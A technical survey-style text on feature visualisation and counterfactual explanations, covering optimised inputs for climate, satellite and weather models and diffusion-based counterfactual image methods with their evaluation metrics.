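Suppose a linear model computes the score $S = 2x_1 - x_2$ from the temperature anomalies of two neighbouring patches of ocean, which are their differences from the long-term average in °C. The derivatives of the score are 2 and −1 everywhere. The table shows an optimisation that starts from zeros and takes steps of size 0.5, first without a penalty and then with the penalty $\tfrac12(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$, which changes the derivatives to $2 - x_1$ and $-1 - x_2$.

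| Step | Map without penalty | Score | Map with penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, −0.5) | 2.5 | (1, −0.5) | 2.5 |
| 2 | (2, −1) | 5 | (1.5, −0.75) | 3.75 |
| 3 | (3, −1.5) | 7.5 | (1.75, −0.875) | 4.375 |
| Limit | grows forever | no limit | (2, −1) | 5 |

Without a penalty, a map with anomalies of hundreds of degrees scores higher than every realistic map. With the penalty, the anomalies stop growing at (2, −1). In both columns, each map after the start is a multiple of the model's weights, so the result correctly shows that the model's weight is positive for the first patch and negative for the second.

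A penalty on differences between neighbours can make the best map misleading. If the researcher also subtracts $\mu(x_1 - x_2)^2$ with $\mu = 0.5$, the best map becomes (1, 0), and the second patch seems irrelevant. With $\mu = 2$ the best map is (0.67, 0.33). This map looks smoother and more natural than (2, −1), but it wrongly suggests that warming the second patch raises the score, when in fact it lowers it.

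Now suppose the researcher starts from a real map, (1, 3), with a score of −1, and wants a score of 4. She uses half the squared difference from the target as the loss and a step size of 0.1. The map moves to (2, 2.5), then (2.5, 2.25), and settles at (3, 2). The total change is (2, −1), again a multiple of the weights. For a linear model, this is also the smallest change that reaches the target, measured as a straight-line distance. Every starting map changes in the same pattern, and only the size and overall sign of the change depend on the map, which matters for one of the climate studies below.

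### What the penalties do to an image

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, list the constraints that researchers had designed by hand up to then. Besides penalties on extreme pixel values, they include:

- *Total variation*, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It suppresses speckle and favours even areas with few edges, and has the side effect shown in the two-pixel example.
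- *Blurring*, which smooths the array during the optimisation. Fine detail survives only if the derivatives keep putting it back.
- *Jitter*, which shifts the image by a few random pixels between steps. A pattern that works only at one exact position gains little, while patterns that work at many positions build up.

Jitter makes sense for photographs because moving a dog ten pixels to the left doesn't change what it is. On a climate map, each pixel represents a fixed place, and a patch of warm water has different consequences off Peru than off Indonesia. Jitter can therefore remove location information that a map model uses.

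Frequency constraints treat the image as a sum of waves, from broad gradations to fine ripples. The optimiser adjusts the waves instead of the pixels, in a way that damps the fine ripples. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) describes a stricter version from 2023, MACO, which fixes each wave's strength at its value in a typical image, so the optimiser can only shift the waves' positions.

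A generator network is the strongest constraint. Nguyen and colleagues searched for the code $y$ that maximises $\Phi_h(G(y)) - \lambda\|y\|$, where $G$ is the generator and $\Phi_h$ is the activation of unit $h$ in the network under study. They set $\lambda$ to 0.005. They clipped each number in the code to a range based on the codes of real images, which improved the pictures substantially.

With a generator this powerful, a realistic picture may reflect the generator more than the network. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training three networks on 2,000 classes each, half containing ordinary photographs and half containing altered copies. They cut the copies into quarters and shuffled the pieces for one network, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the copies for the third. They used the same generator for all three networks. The optimised images for the altered classes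 showed cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out detail, so these properties came from the networks.

This is good evidence about layout, colour and sharpness, but weaker evidence about objects that occur together. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if an image optimised for "lawn mower" contains grass, we can be more confident that the network uses grass. But their generator also learned from photographs, in which lawn mowers often stand on grass, so it could have supplied some of the grass. The experiment with altered photographs doesn't test for that.

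They also found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognisable the image was, and they chose their settings by picking the best-looking results. Their networks are long outdated, but tuning an optimiser by eye is still a problem, because the settings that produce the best-looking images may not be the most informative about the model.

### One composite map of El Niño

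Toms and colleagues tested whether the procedure recovers a climate pattern that scientists already understand. During El Niño, the surface of the east-central tropical Pacific is unusually warm, and during La Niña it is unusually cool. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of eight units each, to distinguish El Niño from La Niña using global maps of monthly sea-surface temperature anomalies. The network learned from 654 maps up to 1990 and correctly classified all 168 later maps.

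The optimisation started from an all-zero map, a sensible choice for anomalies because zero means an average ocean. Starting from random noise gave much the same results. In the tropical Pacific, the optimised map for El Niño closely resembled the average of all observed El Niño maps in both shape and size. Elsewhere, for instance in the Atlantic, some anomalies had a different strength or the wrong sign.

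To see which regions mattered, they used *layerwise relevance propagation*, a saliency method that divides the output among the units of each earlier layer in turn, according to their contribution, until it reaches the pixels. The resulting maps gave little relevance to the Atlantic. An optimised map gives every pixel a value, but a reader can't tell from the map alone which values matter.

The optimised map also merges two kinds of El Niño into one composite. In some years the warming is strongest in the eastern Pacific, and in others it is strongest in the central Pacific. The saliency maps for single months shifted between the two regions depending on the event, so the network could handle both kinds, but the optimised map does not show this.

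The optimised map resembles the real El Niño, but it shows a pattern that accompanies the label in the data, not the definition of the label. The labels came from the average temperature in a single box in the Pacific, so a model could solve the task by reading that box alone. The map extends well beyond the box because neighbouring waters warm together and a strong penalty on large weights during training encouraged the network to spread its weights over many pixels. Toms and colleagues take the network's advantage over a linear regression, which was right for only 81.5% of the maps, as a sign that nonlinear relationships matter. But an average over a box is itself linear, so a better-chosen linear rule should come close to the network.

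They then tried a harder task, predicting whether a place on the west coast of North America would be warmer or cooler than normal. With a lead time of 60 days, the network was right 67% of the time. When they trained networks for different lead times, the optimised maps emphasised the tropical Pacific for predictions months ahead and the North Pacific for temperatures at the same time as the input. Linear regression highlighted the tropics at every lead time. Earlier research had found that the North Pacific has a separate influence, which supports the optimised maps on this point.

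### Correcting the date of a real map

Barnes, Toms and colleagues (2020), in *Indicator patterns of forced change learned by an artificial neural network*, started from real maps instead. They trained a network to identify the year of a global temperature map, using simulations of 1920 to 2099 from 23 climate models, and tested it on simulations from six more. To do this, the network has to detect signs of climate change that stand out from ordinary variability and are consistent across the climate models.

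When Barnes and colleagues subtracted the global average from each map, so that only the regional pattern remained, the network dated observed maps about 30 years too late. It placed the map for 1985 in 2016. They then optimised the 1985 map towards the correct year until the network's answer was right and stayed right, which took 189 steps. The corrected map looks almost the same as the original, but the continents and the North Pacific are cooler and the oceans elsewhere are warmer.

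Because the network learned from simulations, Barnes and colleagues interpret the correction to the 1985 observations as showing where the simulations differ from reality, rather than as an error in the observations. They conclude that the climate models are too cold over land compared with the oceans. The correction for the 2015 map led them to a similar conclusion. In the same way, they corrected a rainfall map for 1985 that the network had dated to 2000, and inferred that the models are too wet off the western coasts of South America and southern Africa.

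They compute the correction by taking small steps and stopping early, with no term for the size of the change. For the linear model with two pixels, this gives the smallest change that produces the right year, but for a network with hidden layers it gives a small change that may not be the smallest. Their description of the correction as the minimum change may therefore not hold for such a network.

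A more serious difficulty is that the corrections may not show why the network misdated a map. In the two-pixel model, the correction had the same pattern for every starting map because it followed the model's weights. If the network is roughly linear near the observed maps, its corrections will also mostly show which pattern makes any map look earlier. For example, if land warms faster than the ocean in the simulations, the correction would make any map look earlier by cooling the land and warming the ocean, even if the network had misdated that map because of, say, the Arctic. The corrections for 1985 and 2015 would share this pattern anyway, so their agreement can't rule out this problem.

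The wrong dates do show that observed and simulated patterns differ. To find out where, one could compare the observed contrast between land and ocean directly with the simulated one. One could also take simulated maps that the network dates too late and correct them in the same way. If these corrections also cool the land, the pattern comes from the network rather than from a bias in the climate models.

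### Images of a wealthy place

Sarmadi, Rögnvaldsson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Explaining Satellite Based Poverty Predictions with Convolutional Neural Networks*, optimised satellite images to maximise a predicted wealth index. They trained a network to predict night-time light from daytime images, each covering 2.24 by 2.24 kilometres. A regression then converted the network's last features into a wealth index for 608 survey sites in Tanzania. Starting from three arrays of random noise, they obtained three images with the highest predicted wealth they could reach.

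The team describes these images as resembling a populated place, with straight main streets, curved minor ones and dots for buildings, but nobody measured the resemblance. People who expect streets and houses can easily see them in lines and dots, and Görgün and colleagues report that optimised images of photographs tend to be full of repeated patterns whatever the class. Three images from one network are weak evidence that it counts streets.

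The same team's experiments with altered real images are more informative. When the team filtered the satellite images to keep only details two or three pixels across (20 to 30 metres), the predictions were almost as good as before. They also cut each image into tiles and shuffled them, and predictions for single images got worse once the tiles were smaller than about 10 pixels (100 metres). These results are consistent with a network that responds to many small structures, such as buildings and pieces of road. Because the network still predicts well when larger tiles are shuffled, it probably doesn't need a connected street plan, even if one appears in an optimised image.

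### Better starting points for weather forecasts

In the studies so far, the optimised input was a picture that people had to interpret. Weather models allow a stricter test, because a forecast made from a map of today's atmosphere can be checked against the later weather.

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) uses GraphCast, a neural network that takes two states of the global atmosphere six hours apart and returns the next one. It can forecast weeks ahead when each output is fed back in. A forecast can go wrong because the network is imperfect or because the starting maps contain errors, and meteorologists have long held that even tiny starting errors grow so fast that forecasts lose their value after about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim asked whether better starting maps exist.

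They started with the ERA5 reconstruction of past weather, ran the forecast and computed its squared error against ERA5 at every six-hour step. Then they traced the derivative of this error back through all the steps to the starting maps and adjusted the maps to reduce the error. A long forecast is hard to optimise all at once, so they began with two days and lengthened the window by three days at a time. They did this for 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020, a year outside GraphCast's training data.

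After ten days, the average error was 86% lower than for forecasts from the unaltered maps. Every forecast improved, by 77% to 91%. In a smaller set of 61 cases optimised over 32 days, the forecasts stayed useful by the customary standard until day 27.5, and were still measurably better on day 33 than those from the unaltered maps. This shows only that starting maps that produce such forecasts exist for GraphCast. The procedure can't be used to forecast future weather, because it needs the later weather to compute the error.

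The changes were about as large as the usual errors in maps of the atmosphere, so the gain may have come from correcting real errors in ERA5 or from cancelling GraphCast's own errors. Either would lower the loss, so GraphCast's forecasts alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

### What a second model adds

To separate changes that make the starting map more accurate from those that only compensate for GraphCast's quirks, Vonich and Hakim gave the optimised maps to Pangu-Weather, which has a different design and different weaknesses. A more accurate starting map should help any good weather model, but there is no reason to expect compensation for GraphCast's quirks to help Pangu-Weather, and it may make the forecast worse.

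After four days, the optimised maps had cut GraphCast's error by 62% and Pangu-Weather's by 21%, the largest gain Pangu-Weather reached. Some Pangu-Weather forecasts became worse. The smaller gain implies that the optimised maps mix real corrections with adjustments specific to GraphCast. The same researchers' earlier study of a single heatwave in 2021 had found comparable gains in both models and suggested that model errors played little part, but the larger sample overturned this.

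The real share of the improvement may be larger or smaller than the third suggested by the ratio of 21 to 62. Pangu-Weather takes only one of the two optimised states and has no input for vertical wind or rainfall, so part of the correction never reaches it. Converting the maps to its finer grid also introduces errors. These differences would shrink the gain even if every change were a true correction. But both models learned from ERA5 and may share some quirks, so a gain in both doesn't prove that the map is better. Running the optimised maps through a traditional physics-based model, which Vonich and Hakim mention as a future step, would be a more independent test.

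On average, the changes strengthen the circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Weather balloon measurements suggest that ERA5 makes part of this circulation too weak, so the average change is hard to explain as a quirk of GraphCast. However, adding the average change alone to the starting maps lowers the error by only 1 to 2%. Nearly all of the gain comes from changes specific to each date, and there is no such outside evidence for those.

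Vonich and Hakim also discuss whether the optimised maps are adversarial examples. They point out that attackers try to increase a network's error, whereas their optimisation reduced it. This argument is weak because an attacker can also minimise the distance to a chosen wrong answer. A better argument is that the optimiser could adjust only two atmospheric states and had to match up to 128 later ones, which left it little room to encode the future in meaningless detail. A large effect from a tiny change, the usual sign of an adversarial example, can't identify one here because the real atmosphere is also highly sensitive to tiny changes.

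### What an optimum leaves open

The images in this section are inputs at which a model's output is high, but they don't necessarily show how the model treats real images, which is what researchers usually want to know. For example, two models could each take a single pixel whose value $x$ ranges from 0 to 5, with all training images having values between 0 and 1. One model returns $x$ everywhere. The other returns $1 - x$ up to $x = 1$ and $x - 1$ above that. Both have their highest output at $x = 5$, so a search over the full range returns the same optimised input for both. Yet on real images, a brighter pixel raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

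Penalties and generators reduce this problem by keeping the search near real images, but they don't guarantee that the model processes the result like a real image. Görgün and colleagues compared activations in one of the last layers of ResNet50, a widely used 50-layer photograph classifier, for real and optimised images of five dog breeds. In a two-dimensional plot, the real photographs formed five separate clusters, while the images made with frequency constraints formed a single cluster far from all of them. Such plots distort distances, so the size of the gap means little, but images of five different breeds should not cluster together if the network processes them like photographs of those breeds.

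The network's classifications confirm the mismatch. In the team's test, ResNet50 assigned only 29% of the images that MACO had optimised for its classes to the intended class. It classified one image optimised for a Maltese dog as a silky terrier, with coral reef scoring second. The optimiser had raised the raw score of the intended class, but evidently it had also raised the scores of other classes.

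People can also make a network's visualisations mislead on purpose.

Optimised inputs can still be a useful source of hypotheses, provided that someone then tests the hypotheses on real data. Nguyen and colleagues did so with a network that recognises human activities in videos. The videos they optimised for it jumped abruptly from frame to frame, which suggested that the network's output did not depend on frame order. They then shuffled the frames of a real video, and the output hardly changed.

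### Matching the statistics of real images

In VITAL, by Görgün and colleagues, the optimiser adjusts an image until the network's internal activations are distributed like those for real images of the same class, instead of maximising the output.

A channel is one of the feature maps that a layer produces. For each channel in a few chosen layers, VITAL sorts the activations from all positions in the image being optimised by size. It does the same for 50 real images and averages their sorted lists. The loss is the mean squared difference between the optimised image's list and this average. For example, suppose a channel responds to dogs' eyes and has four positions. Real images give the sorted list 5, 1, 0, 0 on average, while an image with eyes everywhere gives 5, 5, 5, 0. The differences are 0, 4, 5 and 0, so the loss is (16 + 25)/4 = 10.25. Reducing this loss discourages the surplus eyes,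 which activation maximisation would have favoured.

The team used CLIP, a separate network trained to match pictures with text, to measure how recognisable the results are. The table gives the share of images made from ResNet50 that each network assigned to the intended class. DeepInversion, an earlier method, raises the class score while also using some statistics of the network's features.

| Images | Correct according to ResNet50 | Correct according to CLIP |
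|---|---|---|
| Frequency constraints | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | not reported | 69.1% |

CLIP serves as an independent check here, as Pangu-Weather did for GraphCast. ResNet50 assigns every DeepInversion image to its intended class, but CLIP, which was not used to make the images, does so for fewer than a third of them.

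Görgün and colleagues also ran a study with 58 people. Participants rated how well an image matched a given word, rated how well an image generated for an inner unit matched the photographs that activate that unit most, and described images in their own words. VITAL did best in all three tasks. In the free descriptions, its median similarity to the correct class name was more than 0.2 higher than for the other methods, where a perfect match scores 1. VITAL still fails on complicated scenes. Because sorting discards the positions of the activations, it can put parts in the wrong place, as in one distorted image of a Persian cat.

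These measurements show that people and CLIP recognise the classes, but not that the images contain only what ResNet50 uses. VITAL copies statistics from real photographs of the class, including those of early layers, and these statistics reflect everything in the photographs, whether or not it affects the decision. When the team weights each activation by its relevance to the output, computed with layerwise relevance propagation, the image for the mushroom class "agaric" shows mainly the cap, while the unweighted version shows a whole mushroom. The team describes this as a trade-off between being understandable and being faithful to the network.

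For units inside the network, where VITAL uses the weighting by default, the VITAL paper compared responses to the optimised images with responses to the 50 real images that activate each unit most. VITAL's images, which are designed to imitate real ones, activated the units slightly more than these photographs did on average. The images from MACO and from plain frequency constraints activated them less than the photographs did, although those methods are designed to maximise activation.

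### Optimising words instead of pixels

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) restricts the search differently. It optimises a short text, from which a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into a picture step by step, generates an image. DEXTER needs only the classifier and no photographs, unlike diffusion methods for making counterfactual images, which start from a given photograph.

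The text is a fixed phrase with some blanks. The language model BERT fills in the blanks, Stable Diffusion draws the picture, and the classifier returns the probability of the target class. The derivative then travels back through all three networks to a small set of numbers placed in front of BERT's input. Only these numbers change, and they steer BERT towards other words. The derivative is weak after such a long path, so the team added a more direct signal that rewards BERT for repeating the words that have given the best average results so far. Finally, another model captions the successful images, and a language model uses the captions to summarise what the classifier seems to respond to.

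On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 100 participants compared DEXTER's images with those of DiffExplainer, an earlier method that optimises the numerical form of a prompt without requiring real words. They saw the images next to heat maps of the regions that the classifier relied on in real photographs, and judged what the images had in common with these regions. They preferred DEXTER for meaning and context, and DiffExplainer for shape, texture and colour. They reported seeing no similarity less often for DEXTER than for DiffExplainer. The difference between the methods is statistically significant, but not overwhelmingly so ($p = 0.032$).

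That result makes sense because words can name a beach or a snorkel but are poor at specifying textures, so DEXTER may miss a classifier's reliance on fine surface detail. The diffusion model also adds things that the text doesn't mention. If the optimised text mentions a fish, the picture will probably contain water, and the summary may then list water as something the classifier responds to. Carnemolla and colleagues can read the optimised text, which helps because a feature named there is better supported than one that appears only in the picture. Settling whether the classifier responds to water would require adding "without water" to the text, or removing the water from the picture, and running the classifier again.

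This approach is currently of little use for map inputs, because a general-purpose image generator can draw something that looks like a magnetogram, but its pixels aren't field strengths in gauss. VITAL's approach would be easier to transfer, because it needs only a trained network and a set of real maps to take the statistics from.

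## Counterfactual images made with generative models

The temperature map that Barnes and colleagues corrected looked almost the same as the original, but a climate scientist can subtract one from the other and read the difference in degrees. A photograph altered in the same way easily becomes an adversarial example, which differs from the original by a speckle that doesn't show whether the model responds to a smile or to the lighting. Researchers who make counterfactual images from photographs therefore use a generative model to keep the changes realistic.

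Researchers use generative models to make counterfactual images in two ways. In a *minimal-change search*, the researcher chooses the output she wants from the model being tested, such as "not smiling", and an algorithm looks for the smallest realistic change to the photograph that produces it. In *attribute editing*, she chooses the change, such as adding glasses, and records what happens to the output. Stress tests of medical models often use attribute editing.

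A minimal-change search stops once the prediction changes, so a feature it leaves unchanged may still affect the prediction. Editing a feature can show that it has little or no effect, provided the edit changes nothing else.

### The smallest change that alters the prediction

Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, give the standard form of the search:

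$$x' = \arg\min_{\tilde{x}}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(\tilde{x}),\, y'\big) + \lambda\, d(\tilde{x}, x).$$

Here $x$ is the original image and $y'$ is the desired output. The prediction loss $\mathcal{L}$ is large when the model's output is far from $y'$, $d$ measures the distance from $x$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to that distance.

The weight $\lambda$ is hard to choose, and a solution may fall short of the desired output. For example, the linear model with two ocean patches from the previous section gives the map (1, 3) a score of $2x_1 - x_2 = -1$. Suppose the researcher wants a score of 4, uses half the squared error as the loss, and adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}$ times the squared distance from the original map. With $\lambda = 5$, the best map is (2, 2.5), which scores only 1.5. A smaller $\lambda$ brings the score closer to 4, but the score reaches 4 only when $\lambda = 0$.

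For photographs, a worse problem is that the smallest change is rarely one that a person can see. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers. If each of them affects the score by only 0.0001 per brightness level, shifting all of them by one level out of 255, each in the right direction, changes the score by almost 20. Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, note that the search for the closest image with a different prediction defines an adversarial example. They therefore add the condition

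$$q_{y'}(\tilde{x}) \ge \varepsilon,$$

where $q_{y'}$ is the probability density of real images of the target class. Nobody knows this density for photographs, so a generative model has to stand in for it.

### Searching the codes of a generator

To search the codes of a generator $G$ from a given image, researchers first need an encoder $E$, which finds the code of that image, so that $G(E(x)) \approx x$. The *latent space* is the space of all such codes. Goldwasser and Hooker start from the code of the original, $z = E(x)$, and repeat the step

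$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\, \nabla_z f(G(z))$$

until $f(G(z))$ reaches the target, where $\eta$ is the step size. The last $G(z)$ is the counterfactual image. A good generator produces little speckle, so the search avoids most of it. The algorithm has no distance term and no $\lambda$. Like the correction of the 1985 temperature map, it starts at the original and stops early, so the change may not be the smallest possible.

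One demonstration of the method uses handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, with codes of 64 numbers. For a 6 that the classifier had read as a 0, the search lengthened the stroke at the top left until the classifier read it as a 6. It turned a 4 into a 9 by extending and curling the left prong. These changes make sense to a person, but they are weak evidence about the classifier. The generator learned from digits, and any path from a 4 to a 9 through only plausible digits has to close the loop at the top, whatever the classifier responds to.

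Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows*, write realism into the loss. Their search minimises

$$\lambda_1 \max\big(0.5 + \epsilon - p(y'\,|\,G(z')),\, 0\big) + \lambda_2 \|z' - z\| - \lambda_3 \log p_F(z'\,|\,y') + \lambda_4\, \mathrm{LPIPS}\big(x, G(z')\big).$$

The first term becomes zero once the classifier gives the target class a probability of $0.5 + \epsilon$, which is 0.55 in the experiments on faces. The second term keeps the new code near the old one. In the third, $p_F$ comes from a normalizing flow, a kind of network that can compute the probability density of a code exactly. LPIPS compares two images by their features in a pretrained network. This matches human judgements of similarity better than comparing pixels does.

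Both this loss and the condition of Sevellec and colleagues favour images that are probable *for the target class*, which can hide a shortcut. The network that recognised pneumonia partly by a hospital's metal token is an example. An X-ray of healthy lungs with the token added is realistic and would expose the fault, but it is improbable as an X-ray of pneumonia. A search with a strong class-specific realism term would therefore tend to cloud the lungs as well, making it look as if the network had responded to the disease.

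### Guiding a diffusion model with the classifier

Most recent methods use a diffusion model. Its training data are real images with random noise $\epsilon$ mixed in:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\; x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\; \epsilon,$$

where $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $t$ grows. The model learns to predict the noise in $x_t$, and it can then remove the noise from an image step by step. To make a counterfactual, researchers add enough noise to a photograph to erase its details but not its layout. They then let the model restore the details while the classifier pushes the result towards the target class.

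Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, derive the push from Bayes' rule. The direction that makes an image more probable given a class is the sum of two directions. One makes the image more probable in general, and the diffusion model supplies it. The other makes the class more probable given the image, and it is the classifier's gradient. In terms of the predicted noise $\epsilon_\theta$, this gives

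$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) - \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\;\nabla_{x_t} \log p(y'\,|\,x_t).$$

For example, when $\bar{\alpha}_t = 0.64$, a pixel's noisy value is 0.8 times its clean value plus 0.6 times the noise, so a clean value of 0.5 and noise of 1 give a noisy value of 1.0. If the diffusion model predicts the noise correctly, it recovers (1.0 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If the classifier's derivative at this pixel is 0.2, the noise estimate drops to 1 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.88, and the recovered value becomes (1.0 − 0.6 × 0.88)/0.8 = 0.59. The next denoising step works on the shifted image and tends to remove speckle that real photographs lack while keeping a change such as an opened mouth.

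The formula requires a classifier that works on noisy images, and most classifiers have learned only from clean ones. The main methods differ in how they deal with this:

- *DiME* runs a complete denoising at every step and applies the classifier to the clean result. Oueslati and colleagues put the cost at around 1,800 steps per counterfactual.
- *FastDiME* estimates the clean image in a single step, as in the pixel example. Sevellec and colleagues report that it runs about 20 times faster.
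- *ACE* passes the image through noising and denoising before it reaches the classifier, and runs an ordinary adversarial attack on the whole chain. Afterwards it restores the original pixels outside the changed region.
- *DVCE* also uses a second classifier, one trained to resist adversarial examples. Where the gradients of the two classifiers disagree, it bends the second classifier's gradient towards that of the classifier under test.

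The second classifier in DVCE makes the images clearer, but some of what appears in them may reflect that classifier rather than the one under test.

CounterFlow, the method of Sevellec and colleagues, avoids the search. They pair each training image with a similar image from another class and train a network to turn the first into the second, with an extra loss that rewards a change in the classifier's prediction. After training, making a counterfactual requires no gradients from the classifier. But the network learns the typical differences between the classes, whether or not the classifier uses them. If cats and dogs differ in ears and snout but the classifier uses only the ears, the network still learns from the pairs to change both.

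### Editing one named attribute

Attribute editing produces the image without using the model under test. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (Rasal, Kori and colleagues, 2025) describes a face editor that takes a photograph, its known attributes and a new value for one attribute. A test with such an editor has four steps.

1. *Encode.* The editor runs a deterministic version of the diffusion model backwards, from the photograph to an array of noise. Because this step uses the photograph's actual attributes, the noise holds what the attributes leave out, such as the layout. In the team's best versions, an additional encoder produces a short code for the person's overall appearance.
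2. *Edit.* The researcher changes the attribute. If she has said that one attribute causes another, the second changes too. In the face experiments, smiling causes an open mouth, so an edit of the smile sets both.
3. *Decode.* The diffusion model runs forwards from the same noise and the same code, but with the new attributes.
4. *Check.* The researcher verifies that the intended attribute changed and others did not, then runs the model under test and records its output.

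The first three steps correspond to abduction, action and prediction in causal theory. The editor never receives the gradient of the model under test, so it can't produce an adversarial example aimed at that model. But its own flaws can still affect the output, and editors that fit the same training images equally well can produce different counterfactuals for the same image.

Diffusion models tend to ignore the attributes they receive, so Rasal and colleagues amplify them. The editor predicts the noise once with the new attributes, $\epsilon_{\text{new}}$, and once without any, $\epsilon_{\varnothing}$, and uses

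$$\epsilon_{\varnothing} + \omega\,(\epsilon_{\text{new}} - \epsilon_{\varnothing}).$$

A guidance scale $\omega$ above 1 exaggerates the effect of the attributes. This makes edits more reliable but also changes the rest of the face. For smile edits, raising the scale from no guidance to 3 improved an independent smile detector's score from 92 to 96 out of 100. Over the same range, the error in reproducing an unedited photograph grew from 0.007 to 0.174.

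Comparing a classifier's output for the edited image with its output for the original photograph mixes the effect of the edit with the effect of the editor's imperfect reproduction of the photograph. A cleaner comparison runs the editor twice with the same guidance, once with the new attribute and once with the old one, and compares the classifier's outputs for the two resulting images.

### Checks on a counterfactual image

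Each of the usual checks catches some faults and lets others through.

| Check | What researchers measure | A faulty result that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Share of images for which the prediction changes | An adversarial example |
| Distance | Difference from the original in pixels or in features | An adversarial example, or an unchanged image |
| Realism | Similarity to a collection of real images | A convincing picture of another person |
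| Other attributes | Number of attributes, apart from the intended one, that an independent model judges to have changed | A change in something that has no label |
| Composition | Error after an edit that should change nothing | An editor that never changes anything |
| Reversibility | Error after an edit and its reversal | An editor that never changes anything |
| Effectiveness | Share of edited images in which an independent model finds the intended attribute | An edit that also changes other attributes |

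The flip rate has two meanings in the literature. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, count the images for which the classifier under test changes its decision. A high rate by this measure can come entirely from adversarial examples. Oueslati and colleagues instead use a separate classifier to check whether the intended attribute has appeared, which is closer to effectiveness.

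Realism scores can rank the same methods differently. The most common score, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the average features of two sets of images and how those features vary, and lower is better. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, point out that FID gives counterfactuals scores that are too good, because they share most of their pixels with the real photographs they are compared with. A variant called sFID splits the set of images in half and compares the counterfactuals from one half with the originals from the other. For edits of the smile, ACE has a better FID than DiME (5.9 against 15.8) but a worse sFID (38.2 against 26.8).

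Lenkiewicz and colleagues found a starker conflict between the probability of a code and the quality of its image when they compared their method with two older searches, REVISE and CLARITY, on photographs of faces. REVISE produced the codes with the highest probability density but by far the worst images, with an FID of 443. CLARITY had the lowest density and the best FID, 105. A probable code doesn't guarantee a good image, because the density is computed from the code and not from the decoded image that FID evaluates.

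In 2023, Monteiro and colleagues turned composition, reversibility and effectiveness, which come from the axioms of causal reasoning, into tests for images. Let $e(x, a)$ be image $x$ edited to have the attribute value $a$, and let $a_0$ be the value $x$ already has. Composition measures the difference between $x$ and $e(x, a_0)$, and reversibility measures the difference between $x$ and $e(e(x, a), a_0)$. For effectiveness, a separate predictor estimates the attribute from $e(x, a)$, and the researcher compares the estimate with $a$.

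The tests are informative only when used together. Rasal and colleagues used several editors to try to change one handwritten digit into another. DiffSCM, an earlier editor, had the best reversibility, with about half the error of the team's own editors, but it restored the original images so well because it had hardly changed them. Its results showed the intended digit only 17% of the time.

An editor can do well on all three and still change too much. For example, one that always adds or removes glasses along with a smile could still reproduce unedited photographs, reverse its edits perfectly and reliably produce smiles. Rasal and colleagues would notice this fault because they also run a glasses detector after editing the smile. But such detectors are often trained on the same photographs as the editor. If glasses and some other feature usually occur together in those photographs, a detector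 may respond to the wrong one and report a change that didn't happen or miss a real one.

### Four search methods on six tasks

Bender and colleagues argue that most designers of counterfactual methods have focused on realism and small changes, and have neglected whether the result describes the classifier correctly. They take their criteria from a 1993 list of requirements for explanations in expert systems. *Fidelity* means that the explanation matches what the model does. *Understandability* here means that few features change, and *sufficiency* means that several different counterfactuals are available for one image.

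Their own method, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), also uses a diffusion model, but it follows the gradient of a copy of the classifier under test instead of the classifier's own gradient. They train the copy to reproduce the classifier's outputs more smoothly. SCE stops when the original classifier's decision changes. To obtain a second counterfactual for the same image, it blocks the changes it made for the first.

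Two rates measure the fidelity of the counterfactuals. The *non-adversarial rate* is the share of successful counterfactuals that also change the decision of a second copy of the classifier, trained from different random starting values. A change that exploits a quirk of one set of parameters should fail on the copy. The *dominant rate* applies to tasks with two competing features, one of which the classifier relies on more. It is how often the counterfactuals change that feature divided by how often the feature actually dominates, so 100% is a perfect match.

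The tasks use photographs of faces, microscope images of tissue from different hospitals, and drawings of a square on a plain background. In two tasks, the team added a small copyright-like tag to the photographs so that the tag correlated with smiling. The table gives the flip rate first and the non-adversarial rate second, both in percent.

| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
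| Smile | 99 / 98 | 100 / 91 | 100 / 78 | 81 / 93 |
| Blond hair | 51 / 80 | 92 / 64 | 75 / 52 | 91 / 98 |
| Smile with tag, convolutional network | 34 / 56 | 89 / 12 | 58 / 15 | 94 / 100 |
| Smile with tag, vision transformer | 59 / 55 | 90 / 16 | 75 / 11 | 67 / 64 |
| Square | 3 / 100 | 32 / 28 | 24 / 37 | 100 / 96 |
| Tissue | 57 / 29 | 93 / 45 | 78 / 60 | 53 / 100 |

All four methods use a diffusion model to keep images realistic, but many of their counterfactuals still fail on the copy. DiME changed the classifier's decision for 93% of the tissue images, but fewer than half of these changes also worked on the copy. So realism alone doesn't prevent results that resemble adversarial examples. Bender and colleagues attribute this to small irregularities in the classifier's response that also exist among realistic images.

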